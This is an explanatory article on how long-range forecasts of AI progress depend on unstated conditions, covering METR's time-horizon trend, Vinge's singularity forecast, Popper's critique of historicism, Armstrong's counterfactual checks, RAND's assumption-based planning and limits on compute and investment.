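# Conditional assumptions and track records in long-range forecasts of AI progress

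## What a long-range AI forecast says and what it leaves unsaid

A long-range AI forecast is a claim about what artificial intelligence will be able to do years or decades from now, and usually about when. Such forecasts are about as old as computing. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing estimated how often machines would pass for human in conversation by 2000. As of late 2026, forecasters disagree about whether AI will take over all the work of AI researchers in 2027 or some years later.

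Many long-range AI forecasts are extrapolations. The forecaster picks something that has grown steadily, such as computing power or the length of task an AI system can finish, extends that growth into the future, and finds the date at which it reaches some level. That date holds only if certain other conditions stay true, and forecasters often leave these conditions out, sometimes because they have not noticed them.

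An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a particular milestone. A careful timeline spreads probability over many dates instead of naming a single year. People tend to quote the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks AI is as likely as not to have reached the milestone. A forecaster whose median is 2032 may still give a 10% chance to 2028 and another 10% to "never".

A conditional forecast covers only the case in which a named condition holds, while an unconditional forecast also allows for the chance that it fails. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator thezvi wrote in November 2026 that if nobody acts to slow AI down, it would be surprising not to have something close to an AI that can fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. thezvi also allows that companies or governments may slow the work, which would delay the milestone. An unconditional forecast must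 account for those delays, so it must give the milestone a lower probability of arriving by the end of 2028. To judge how far to trust either kind of forecast, readers look to the track record, meaning the scored outcomes of past forecasts by the same person or method.

### From a trend to a date

Forecasters in 2026 rely heavily on a trend measured by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls METR's chart the most famous in AI. It plots each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

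Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method. They assembled 170 tasks in software and machine learning, the shortest taking a person a second and the longest 30 hours, and timed professionals on most of them. They ran each AI model about eight times on every task, then fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

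Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Both β and h come from the fit, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, which was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon for the models in the paper.

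A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the AI works alone. AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, as METR explains on its running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The person in the comparison is new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, and an experienced colleague would often need far less time.

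GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, while OpenAI's o3, released in spring 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days. METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January with 228 tasks. The long-run doubling time changed little, to 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

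Turning this into a date takes one line of algebra. A quantity that starts at y₀ and doubles every d months stands at y₀ × 2^(m/d) after m months. Set that equal to the target y₁, take logarithms to base 2, and the wait is:

m = d × log₂(y₁/y₀)

Suppose the milestone is an AI with an 80% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Kwa and colleagues chose one month (at 50% success) partly because that is about when a new employee starts to be useful. If the best model's 80% horizon was 4 hours in early 2026, it would have to grow about 42-fold, or double 5.4 times, to reach the milestone. At four months per doubling, this would take a little over 21 months, until around the end of 2027. At seven months per doubling, it would take 38 months, until the spring of 2029.

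The starting value affects the forecast less than the doubling time does, because the doubling time multiplies the whole wait. In February 2026 METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. If the old ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons still held, its 80% horizon was closer to two or three hours than to four. Starting from two hours instead of four adds one doubling, or four months on the fast trend and seven on the slow one.

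The choice of success rate also changes the forecast date. If only 50% success is required, the fast trend goes from 12-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a working month in 15 months. In May 2026, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the headline chart uses this low bar, and only for software tasks. The objection is fair, but it bears more on which milestone people should care about than on whether the trend is real, because Kwa and colleagues found nearly the same doubling time at 80% success.

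A forecaster who is unsure which doubling time to use can give a range. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, did this on 14 January 2026, as she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The leading model then had a 50% horizon of about five hours. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. In a year, a five-hour horizon would grow to about 16 hours if it doubled every seven months and to 40 hours if it doubled every four, so her range is about as wide as the disagreement over the trend. Within weeks METR had published its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and by early March she considered her forecast much too conservative. METR's estimate was also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had solved most of METR's tasks.

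### What the calculation takes for granted

Anyone who dates a milestone this way assumes that the doubling continues at its measured pace. Kwa and colleagues gave an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030 for when AI will complete month-long software tasks half the time, provided that the trend continues and carries over to real work. The interval covers noise in the data and choices of method. They said that most of their uncertainty was about whether those two conditions hold, which the interval doesn't cover. Limits on computing power could slow the trend, and AI that helps to build better AI could speed it up, perhaps to growth faster than exponential.

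Such forecasts also assume, less openly, that every doubling of the time horizon is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data without this assumption and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. By Lee's figures, the leading models crossed most of that easier range between GPT-4 in March 2023 (4 minutes) and o1 in December 2024 (40 minutes), so some of the speed measured since 2023 may be due to those easier doublings. They can't account for all of it, because the rise from 40 minutes to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, about four doublings in 14 months, was entirely above that range.

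The measure also has to represent the ability the forecaster cares about. METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on messier tasks from its own researchers' work. In October 2026, its agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Eight months earlier, a model had reached a 50% success rate on METR tasks that would take a person 12 hours. Naam uses such figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do at work.

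The effect on the forecast date depends on whether the gap between the benchmark and real work is steady or growing. If real work lags the benchmark by a constant factor of five, the milestone slips by 2.3 doublings, or nine months on the fast trend. The widest gap that METR (2026) reports in a note on the measure's limits is for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, where horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter. Even that gap would delay the milestone by only about two years at the same pace. A widening gap is a much bigger problem, because the ability to do real work then doubles more slowly than the benchmark horizon, and the benchmark's doubling time is the wrong one for dating the milestone. Naam thinks the gap is widening. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% between March and October, so the ability is growing quickly, but two readings seven months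 apart are weak evidence of a trend.

METR has begun to test models on less tidy work. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful.

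Finally, the formula has no term for interruptions. A war, a chip shortage or a law that halts the training of new models for a year would delay the predicted outcome by roughly a year. A forecaster who reports only the formula's result is in effect treating the probability of all such events as zero.

### Vinge's forecast of 1993

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, made such a forecast long before there was time-horizon data to plot. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium that within thirty years people would have the means to create greater-than-human intelligence. AI enthusiasts had already been predicting it within thirty years for three decades, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

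The forecast rests on the trend in computer hardware, whose progress he describes as "an amazingly steady curve" over the preceding decades. He names several conditions, though most come pages after the dates. Human-level AI probably needs hardware at least as powerful as a brain, and he expects to need much more powerful hardware than that because the software will take many false starts. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose, who had argued against machine minds, would also have to be wrong, and hardware progress would have to continue without leveling off.

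Vinge also reports how far experts disagreed about the target. At a workshop in 1992, some participants estimated that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most accepted an estimate of ten to forty years to parity. A few suspected that single neurons do far more than generally believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a common rule of thumb, a factor of a thousand takes ten doublings, or 15 years, which puts parity in 2007. A factor of ten billion takes 33 doublings, or 50 years, which puts parity in the 2040s, well outside the forecast window. Vinge concluded that if the shortfall was that large, or if Penrose or Searle was right, there might never be a Singularity, his word for the runaway progress that would follow superhuman intelligence. In that case, he wrote, the sign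 would be hardware performance levelling off in the early 2000s as chip design became too complex to automate.

Vinge's window is a conditional forecast worded as an unconditional one. "I'll be surprised" sounds as if it covers everything that might happen, yet a few pages later he describes futures in which the event never comes, and he gives them no probability. He argues that laws against such machines would fail because the economic and military advantage is so great that a ban only ensures that someone else builds them first. He gives no comparable argument for ignoring other interruptions, such as a long slump or a war.

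Vinge's forecast window closes in 2030, four years from now. His looser forecast of "within thirty years" expired in 2023. Judging the forecast in 2030 may be difficult because Vinge counted several routes to the milestone, including people so closely joined to their computers that they "may reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent". He thought that in 1993 someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

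### Four types of prediction

Dated forecasts are one kind of AI prediction among several. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, count as a prediction any statement about future AI that events could prove false, and sort such statements into four types:

- Timelines and outcome predictions give dates for milestones, such as a machine passing Turing's test by 2000.
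- Scenarios describe what follows if something happens: if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment results.
- Plans claim that a course of action would work, for instance that people could build an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer.
- Issues and metastatements concern the field as a whole or obstacles in its way, such as the claim that nobody can build an AI without a new understanding of what knowledge is.

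Armstrong and colleagues call scenarios and plans conditional, which is easy to see from the wording because each contains an "if" or can easily be rephrased with one. A plan to simulate a brain, for example, does not include a prediction about whether anyone will pay for it. Predictions that give a date usually have no explicit "if", and finding their hidden assumptions takes deliberate work.

The types also depend on one another. The arguments of Penrose and Searle are statements about the field, and Vinge had to assume they were false before he could offer a date. Kwa and colleagues give a dated outcome and its two main conditions in the same sentence, so anyone who quotes only the years makes the forecast look unconditional.

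## How to find the conditions a forecast does not state

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper explained why a forecast drawn from a trend always depends on conditions, whether or not the forecaster states them. He was attacking historicism, his name for the belief that history follows laws towards an inevitable outcome. He thought that Karl Marx, John Stuart Mill and others who held this belief had mistaken trends for laws.

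A law holds everywhere and always, but it predicts nothing until someone adds facts about a particular case, which Popper calls initial conditions. In his example, which Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes at length, the law is that a certain kind of thread breaks under any weight above one pound. The initial conditions are that a thread is of that kind and that someone has hung two pounds on it, so the thread breaks. A trend only summarises what happened in one place over one period, and it lasts as long as the conditions behind it do. Marx described a trend towards the accumulation of means of production, such as machinery, and Popper answered that nobody should expect it to persist in a fast-shrinking population.

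Astronomers predict eclipses without stating any conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper explained that they combine a conditional prediction with the knowledge that its conditions hold. They can know this far in advance because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive. Human society is none of these, so anyone who predicts when a social or technical change will happen has to judge whether the conditions will last.

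Popper's remedy was to keep trying to imagine conditions under which the trend would disappear. He wrote that historicists could not do this and suffered from "a poverty of imagination".

In *Historical Laws*, a 1959 response to Popper's book, a critic complained that it was often impossible to tell who had ever held the view Popper was attacking. AI forecasters could make the same complaint, because few of them would say, if asked, that their trend will continue under any conditions, and Kwa and colleagues explicitly named two conditions.

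### Writing out the argument

Armstrong and colleagues offer a procedure for finding missing conditions. The reader first restates the forecast's conclusion as a claim that events could prove true or false. If a paper predicts an "Omega point" in 2040, for example, the reader has to work out what would count as one and, more importantly, what would not.

Sometimes little of a claim remains after this step. The computer scientist Bruce Edmonds argued that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. His argument rules out almost nothing, though it sounds like a case against AI, because it allows for a program that beats every human in every situation a human will ever meet. The aim of the step is to find the most reasonable version of a claim that someone could check, and Armstrong and colleagues warn against using it to make an opponent look silly.

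Next, the reader writes out the argument line by line and looks for gaps. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, describe a common kind of forecast as "Moore's law hence AI". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A forecast of this kind runs roughly as follows:

1. Computing power doubles every two years.
2. At that rate, computers will match the human brain's operations per second in a certain year.
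3. So human-level AI will arrive in that year.

The conclusion needs several more premises. The doubling has to continue until then, and the estimate of the brain's power has to be about right. Someone has to be willing to pay for the machine and use it for this purpose. People also have to know how to turn that much computing power into intelligence, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often skipped this step.

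A forecaster may never have thought about such a premise. In 1955 four researchers proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College, where ten people would try to make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. One of the four, Nathaniel Rochester, had designed the IBM 701, a computer with about nine kilobytes of memory. Armstrong and colleagues point out that anyone who expected computers like that to think was assuming that most of the brain's processing is wasted. They add that in 1955 this assumption was neither obviously wrong nor obviously right.

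Jordan (1963) observed in *Philosophy and Ideology* that someone who knows several of a trend's conditions can never be certain that there are no others, so nobody can finish a list of them. As a practical limit, Armstrong and Sotala suggest stopping when most people on either side agree that the listed assumptions are what they really disagree about. They warn that going further can turn a prediction into a hundred pages of special cases.

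If the date comes from a formula, the reader can also change each number in turn and check whether the conclusion still holds. For example, the claim that AI will have an 80% time horizon of one working month before 2028 holds narrowly if the horizon is four hours in early 2026 and doubles every four months. It fails if the horizon starts at two hours or takes seven months to double. Anyone who makes this claim is therefore assuming both the higher starting point and the faster doubling. The weaker claim that AI will get there before 2030 holds for every combination of these values, though in the slowest case AI reaches the milestone only in late 2029.

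Armstrong and colleagues note that this tests a model's robustness more than its accuracy. No choice of starting value or doubling time represents a world in which the doubling stops.

### Imagining a different history

Some forecasters offer a pattern without explaining it, so readers have no stated causes to question. For these cases, Stuart Armstrong devised what he calls a counterfactual resiliency check. In *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models* (2012), he imagines that history had gone differently in some way the model ignores, and asks whether the model would still have worked.

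One way to check for an unstated condition is to imagine different past data that would change the model's date but not the real outcome. Another is to imagine a different outcome with the same data. If either case is easy to imagine, the outcome depends on something the model leaves out.

Armstrong gives the toy example of a person who maintains that the West was bound to dominate the world four centuries after Martin Luther published his theses in 1517, whatever happened outside Europe. If huge asteroids had landed in the English Channel some time after 1517, the prediction would be the same, but it would be wrong. The person will protest that "barring asteroids" was obvious. But now that the condition has been stated, the discussion can move on to less obvious ones.

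Armstrong applied the check to three real models. The economist Robin Hanson treats human history as a series of jumps in the rate of growth, which came with larger brains, hunting, farming and industry. He uses the gaps between the jumps and the growth rates after them to extrapolate another jump about three centuries after the industrial revolution, after which the economy would double every week or two. Hanson argues that this could plausibly happen only if people can copy minds, as AI or as brain emulations (computer simulations of human brains).

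Armstrong argues that the earlier jumps, whose dates are the model's inputs, could easily have come at other times. A harsher climate could have kept people hunting for far longer, and farming could have started earlier if there had been hundreds of domesticable species instead of 30 or 40. The ancient Greeks might have industrialised. In each of these histories, someone using Hanson's method would get a different date for AI, although AI would be no easier or harder to build. Armstrong argues that the date of emulation could easily have been different too. If humans had descended from a hibernating species, their brains might be simple to preserve and slice for scanning, and the first emulations might have run in the 1960s or 1970s. Anyone who accepts the model therefore has to believe that the earlier jumps could not have come at very different times, and that the structure of the brain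 has little effect on when emulation arrives.

Readers of Armstrong's post disputed the history. One pointed out that iron was long too expensive and brittle for boilers, and that animals walking in a circle were a cheaper source of power until coal mining developed. Another noted that people invented farming independently in at least seven places within a few thousand years, after a couple of million years without it, which makes its timing look less like chance. A third calculated that a Greek industrial revolution would have cut the gap between farming and industry from about 12,000 years to about 10,000, and guessed that this would move Hanson's date by perhaps a decade. These replies badly weaken the Greek example. They don't address the example of the hibernating ancestors, which is the bigger problem for Hanson because his model contains nothing about brains that could make emulation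 easier or harder.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil goes back much further in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), where he proposed a law of accelerating returns under which the evolution of life, the development of technology and the growth of computing power are all one accelerating process. Extended forward, this process leads to explosive growth this century. Armstrong and colleagues easily found events that could have disrupted it. A meteor impact or a nearby gamma-ray burst could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years or more, and a deadlier second Black Death could have brought down the nations of Europe before the Renaissance. Small, isolated populations can also lose technology, as happened in Tasmania. Anyone who thinks a single law sets the pace of all this has to reject much of what scientists and historians believe about planets, evolution and societies. Armstrong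 and colleagues searched for an evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who agreed with Kurzweil and found none.

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds up far better when it covers only the recent growth of computing. His dated predictions rest mainly on this narrower version, so their successes and failures are evidence about computing trends and only weak evidence about evolution.

Moore's law is harder to break. Armstrong imagines that the chip maker Intel went bankrupt early on, that nobody discovered photolithography (the use of light to print circuits on silicon), or that nobody thought of some important use for computers. None of these would clearly have stopped the doubling, which continued through large changes in technology and in what people used computers for. Stopping it would take something on the scale of a collapse of technological civilisation, so one condition is that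 this civilisation survives. Another may be a free market. Armstrong and colleagues mention that Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones, and that some people argue they did not follow Moore's law at all.

The same check works on METR's time-horizon trend. If any one AI company had failed in 2020, its rivals would probably have kept the curve close to where it is now. But if investors had refused to pay for ever larger training runs, the horizon very likely would not have kept doubling about every seven months. The trend therefore depends on continued growth in funding and computing power, a condition that is not in the formula.

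### Disputes about the check

One of Armstrong's readers objected that imagination is a poor guide to what could have happened. If a counterfactual is plausible only because the critic says so, the argument rests on the critic's word. Another reader gave the example of the 1887 Michelson–Morley experiment, which counted against the idea that light travels through an "ether". The experiment needed extremely precise screws, which probably did not exist a century earlier. Few people would think to ask about screws, so it is easy to imagine someone carrying out the experiment in 1787.

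Armstrong answers that the check is meant to start an argument about causes. Once a critic has described an alternative history, defenders of the model can abandon the model, show that it rules that history out, or show that the outcome would have been the same. Everyone learns more from any of these responses than from "that feels right to me". The answer is reasonable, but it means that people can use the check to find disagreements and have to settle them by other means.

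Another objection was that Armstrong tested Moore's law too gently, since an asteroid that killed half of humanity in 1985 would have ended that trend too. He replied that he had used only the kinds of event that each model already covers. Kurzweil's curve spans billions of years of meteor strikes, so one more should not break it, and Moore's law has held through past recessions. Another suggestion was that the difference comes simply from the number of past cases, because Hanson has about four jumps, while Moore's law had about 25 doublings by then.

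A more serious weakness, which Armstrong half concedes, is that a trend can pass the check either because it is robust or because nobody understands it well enough to see how it might end. He writes that nobody knows what causes Moore's law, and that people therefore cannot use their other knowledge to break it. Processor clock speeds had also risen quickly for decades, but they had levelled off by the time he wrote, with no catastrophe and no change of economic system. Someone who ran the check on clock speeds in 1995 might well have passed them. Passing the check is therefore weaker evidence for a trend than failing it is against one.

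### Effort and new ideas

The most important unstated premise in many AI forecasts is about what kind of progress the milestone needs. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish "grind", where enough work and money will reach the goal, from "insight", where someone must first have an unexpected idea.

People predict the results of sustained effort fairly well. Managers who aren't directly involved in a project are often good at estimating how long it will take. Even video games, which take a lot of invention, tend to come out not too far from the planned date. Moore's law is the extreme case, in which the work of many engineers in many fields averages out to a steady curve.

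It is much harder to predict when new ideas will arrive. In both 2012 and 2014, Armstrong and his co-authors used the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 that nobody had proved when they wrote. Its age suggested that a proof would probably not come soon, but there was little other evidence about when one would. Mathematicians at least knew which statement they had to prove, whereas nobody can list the ideas that AI still lacks, if it lacks any.

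Popper argued that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge, or the parts of its history that depend on that knowledge, because nobody can know today what they will only discover tomorrow. In a preface that *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, he limited the argument to developments that the growth of knowledge may influence, which include AI progress.

A forecaster who assumes that effort is enough to reach a milestone can take the date from a trend and the margin of error from the scatter of points around it. If the milestone also needs a new idea, waiting for that idea may push the date back, and there is hardly any data for estimating how long the wait will be. Leaving out that wait removes what may be the largest uncertainty in the calculation. The forecast then looks better supported by evidence, because its range spans a few years when it should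 perhaps span decades.

Armstrong and colleagues ask forecasters who use effort-based models to argue that effort is enough, and they thought that predictions about brain emulation were among the few to do so convincingly. They say that the distinction between progress that needs effort and progress that needs new ideas is a matter of degree. Moore's law needed many new ideas, but these came from so many people that no single idea set the pace. METR's trend may be similar, because AI companies have changed their training methods more than once since 2019 and the horizon has kept doubling. Where AI can help find new ideas, companies can also, to some extent, get more of them by using more computing power. Forecasters can fairly safely assume that small ideas will keep arriving at the usual rate, but it is riskier to assume that no single large idea is missing, and a forecaster who does so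 should say why.

### Tools from military planning and intelligence

The US Army ran into a related problem when it tried to plan up to 30 years ahead by extrapolating trends into a most likely future. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) consider this sensible when the most likely future has at least an even chance of happening, but they argue that no single future was that likely after the Cold War. Their research institute, RAND, had developed a method that works back from an existing plan to what the planners have taken for granted.

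The planners first list their assumptions about the future. They then pick out each assumption that is both load-bearing (the plan would have to change significantly if it failed) and vulnerable (a plausible event within the planning period could make it fail). For each of these, they choose a signpost, an event or threshold that would show the assumption is weakening. They also plan actions to protect the assumption or prepare for its failure, but these matter less to someone who only wants to judge a forecast.

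Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), gives the example of a romantic dinner on a restaurant patio. Most hosts will realize that the plan assumes good weather. This assumption is vulnerable, and a forecast of rain that morning is a signpost that it may fail. The host may also be assuming, without ever having thought about it, that the guest can eat seafood.

To find unstated assumptions, Dewar and colleagues look at the choices in a plan. If an army decides to emphasise attack over defence, its planners must believe something about future wars that makes attack more useful. A promise to train excellent soldiers reveals much less, because any army would make it. Forecasters' choices also reveal assumptions. Someone who fits METR's trend only to models released since 2024 gets a much shorter doubling time than the long-run one, and must believe that whatever sped up progress in 2024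 will last.

Dewar and colleagues applied the method to a draft of the Army's future doctrine and found 23 assumptions, eight of which the Army had not stated. Of the examples they give, only the unstated ones were arguably load-bearing, such as the assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective. This is a single case, judged by the people who developed the method, but it fits Dewar's later experience that outsiders often supply the critical assumption. He recommends showing outsiders the list with a note that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, which tempts people to add one.

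Intelligence analysts have a shorter procedure called the key assumptions check, in which they write down the assumptions behind a judgement and question each one. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* recommends this and other structured techniques to analysts, who must work with incomplete information and the ordinary limits of the human mind. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027", does something similar with stories about the future of AI. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* suggests asking, among other questions, what happens if AI takes longer to arrive than the writer expects, or if it is much harder to make safe.

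There is little evidence on whether any of this makes forecasts more accurate. Dewar and colleagues admit that no short-term test can prove a planning method, and they rely instead on whether planners find theirs useful. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016) reviewed 63 finished intelligence products. The minority whose writers openly used structured techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes than the rest. But a broader range can still miss what happens, and the analysts who chose to use the techniques may already have been more careful. The review also found that the agencies had done almost no systematic evaluation of their own.

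### Questions to put to a forecast

A reader with only a few minutes can get a good part of the benefit by asking:

- What would have to happen by the given date for the forecast to be right, and how could someone check?
- Which steps between the trend and the milestone has the forecaster left out?
- Which numbers, changed within reason, would move the date by more than a year?
- What could have stopped this trend in the past, and could it happen before the date?
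- Does anyone know why the trend has held so far?
- Does the milestone need a new idea, or only more of what people are already doing?
- Why did the forecaster choose this measure, and why does the trend line start in that year?
- What would be the first visible sign that one of the conditions was failing?

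## Assumptions about inputs and interruptions

AI has improved quickly because companies have put more and more money, chips, electricity, data and research staff into building it. The computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training grows 3.5-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI*, a set of figures that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026. Researchers have also found algorithms that achieve the same performance with less computing power.

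A trend in AI's abilities therefore continues at its old pace only if these inputs keep growing. A company that spent the same amount on training every year would still make progress as chips and algorithms improved, but far more slowly than the trend.

### A worked example

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. Suppose, for illustration, that computing power grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold. If growth in computing power slows to 1.4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency still grows threefold, effective compute grows 4.2-fold. The same progress then takes about 1.7 times as long (log 12 ÷ log 4.2).

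The figure of 1.4 roughly matches what would happen if spending stopped growing. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen by 49% a year since 2023, and its longer-run estimate is about 30%.

The calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving threefold a year even though computing power has almost stopped growing. That may be wrong, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. If algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as the growth of computing power, the delay is much longer:

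| Illustrative case | Computing power, per year | Algorithmic efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Time for three years' progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep growing | 4× | 3× | 12× | 3 years |
| Only computing power slows | 1.4× | 3× | 4.2× | 5.2 years |
| Both slow | 1.4× | 1.3× | 1.8× | 12.4 years |

The threefold figure is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates, all between about threefold and fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates sixtyfold by tracking the least computing power that any model has needed to reach a given level of ability. If algorithms kept improving at that rate, the slowdown in computing power would stretch three years to only 3.7. But the sixtyfold figure measures how fast the computing power needed to match earlier models falls, which may have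 little to do with how fast the best models improve.

### Time horizons under slower growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth in computing power would do to METR's trend. They assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute, and that computing power, rather than staff, limits how fast researchers can improve algorithms. Write g for a growth rate, C for the computing power that goes into training, E for the computing power that goes into experiments, and A for algorithmic efficiency. After a short period of adjustment, their model reduces to two lines:

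g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E)

g(horizon) = γ × (g(C) + g(A))

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, β how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and γ how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute. If C and E grow at the same rate, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that shared rate, so halving the shared rate also halves the horizon's growth rate.

To check that γ is constant, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models in the same family share their algorithms. A single slope, with γ at about 0.45, explained about 91% of the variation within families. At that value, using ten times the computing power for training makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers do not consider the evidence decisive.

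OpenAI's own spending projections imply that the growth of its computing power will slow from about 2028. In the model, AI then reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success the delay is seven years, because more of the growth needed for the harder milestone comes after the slowdown. If the flattening is real, even a one-week horizon at 50% success is delayed by seven years instead of two. Adding research staff to the model changes little, since halving the growth of computing power still cuts the horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%.

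The model does not account for the possibility that AI will do enough of the research to speed up progress without more chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that there is a good chance this will happen.

The last two years also fit the model badly. METR's doubling time fell from about seven months to about three for models released since 2024. If the horizon followed computing power alone, the growth rate of computing power should have roughly doubled too, but Epoch AI still measures the same fivefold growth in the computing power used for training. Its index of AI capabilities has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, so a change of method probably explains much of the difference. Slower growth in computing power might therefore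 cause a delay of less than seven years.

However, that change of method may not keep producing gains at the same rate. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), project leader Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that companies sped up progress by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. They could do this while reinforcement learning was a small part of training. Once it makes up most of training, they can expand it only as fast as training as a whole.

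### How long the inputs can keep growing

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether the computation used to train AI models could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate, the largest training run in 2030 would take 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took. Electricity seemed likely to be the tightest limit, with enough available for a run between a tenth of that size and ten times it. Chip supply was the next tightest, and might support a run between half that size and 25 times it. Epoch concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations was likely to be feasible, but did not try to settle whether anyone would pay for it.

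Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind and published in September 2025, added investment to the analysis. It concludes that growth in all the main inputs will probably continue to 2030, and that investment is the largest uncertainty. A cluster of chips for the largest training runs would cost about $200 billion by then.

That same month, Epoch AI also published an argument that companies' total computing power would soon grow more slowly. A company can rent a few hundred chips almost immediately, but a data centre takes one or two years to build and a new chip factory four or five. By its estimate, every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between the decision to build and the result. A trillion-dollar cluster, due around 2030 on the existing trend, would slip to about 2035. The computing power used for training could keep growing at its current pace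 for another year or two if companies gave training a larger share of their chips.

*AI in 2030* estimates that a leading training run uses about 2.5% of the world's AI computing capacity, and that this capacity grows 2.3-fold a year. If the compute used in leading runs keeps growing fivefold a year, a run would need roughly a quarter of the world's capacity after three years and all of it in a little under five. Unless chip production speeds up or training runs get much longer, the fivefold trend has to end by about 2030.

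By late 2026, the inputs gave a mixed picture:

- **Chips.** The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation.
- **Construction.** Builders have so far done better than the argument about delays implied. In 2025 Epoch reported that Meta's Hyperion data centre was due in late 2029 or 2030. By Epoch AI's latest count it should have the power of 3.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips by January 2028, more than twice the largest site today.
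- **Electricity.** According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest sites are now close to a gigawatt. At that pace one would reach six gigawatts, Epoch's 2024 estimate of what the 2030 training run would need, in early 2029.
- **Money.** The same collection includes a June 2026 analysis of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, whose combined capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Beyond that point they have to borrow, sell shares or run down their savings to keep building.

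Money is probably the tightest of these limits over several years. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated AI capital spending at nearly $1 trillion a year. If it doubled every year, it would reach about $8 trillion in 2029, roughly a quarter of current US GDP.

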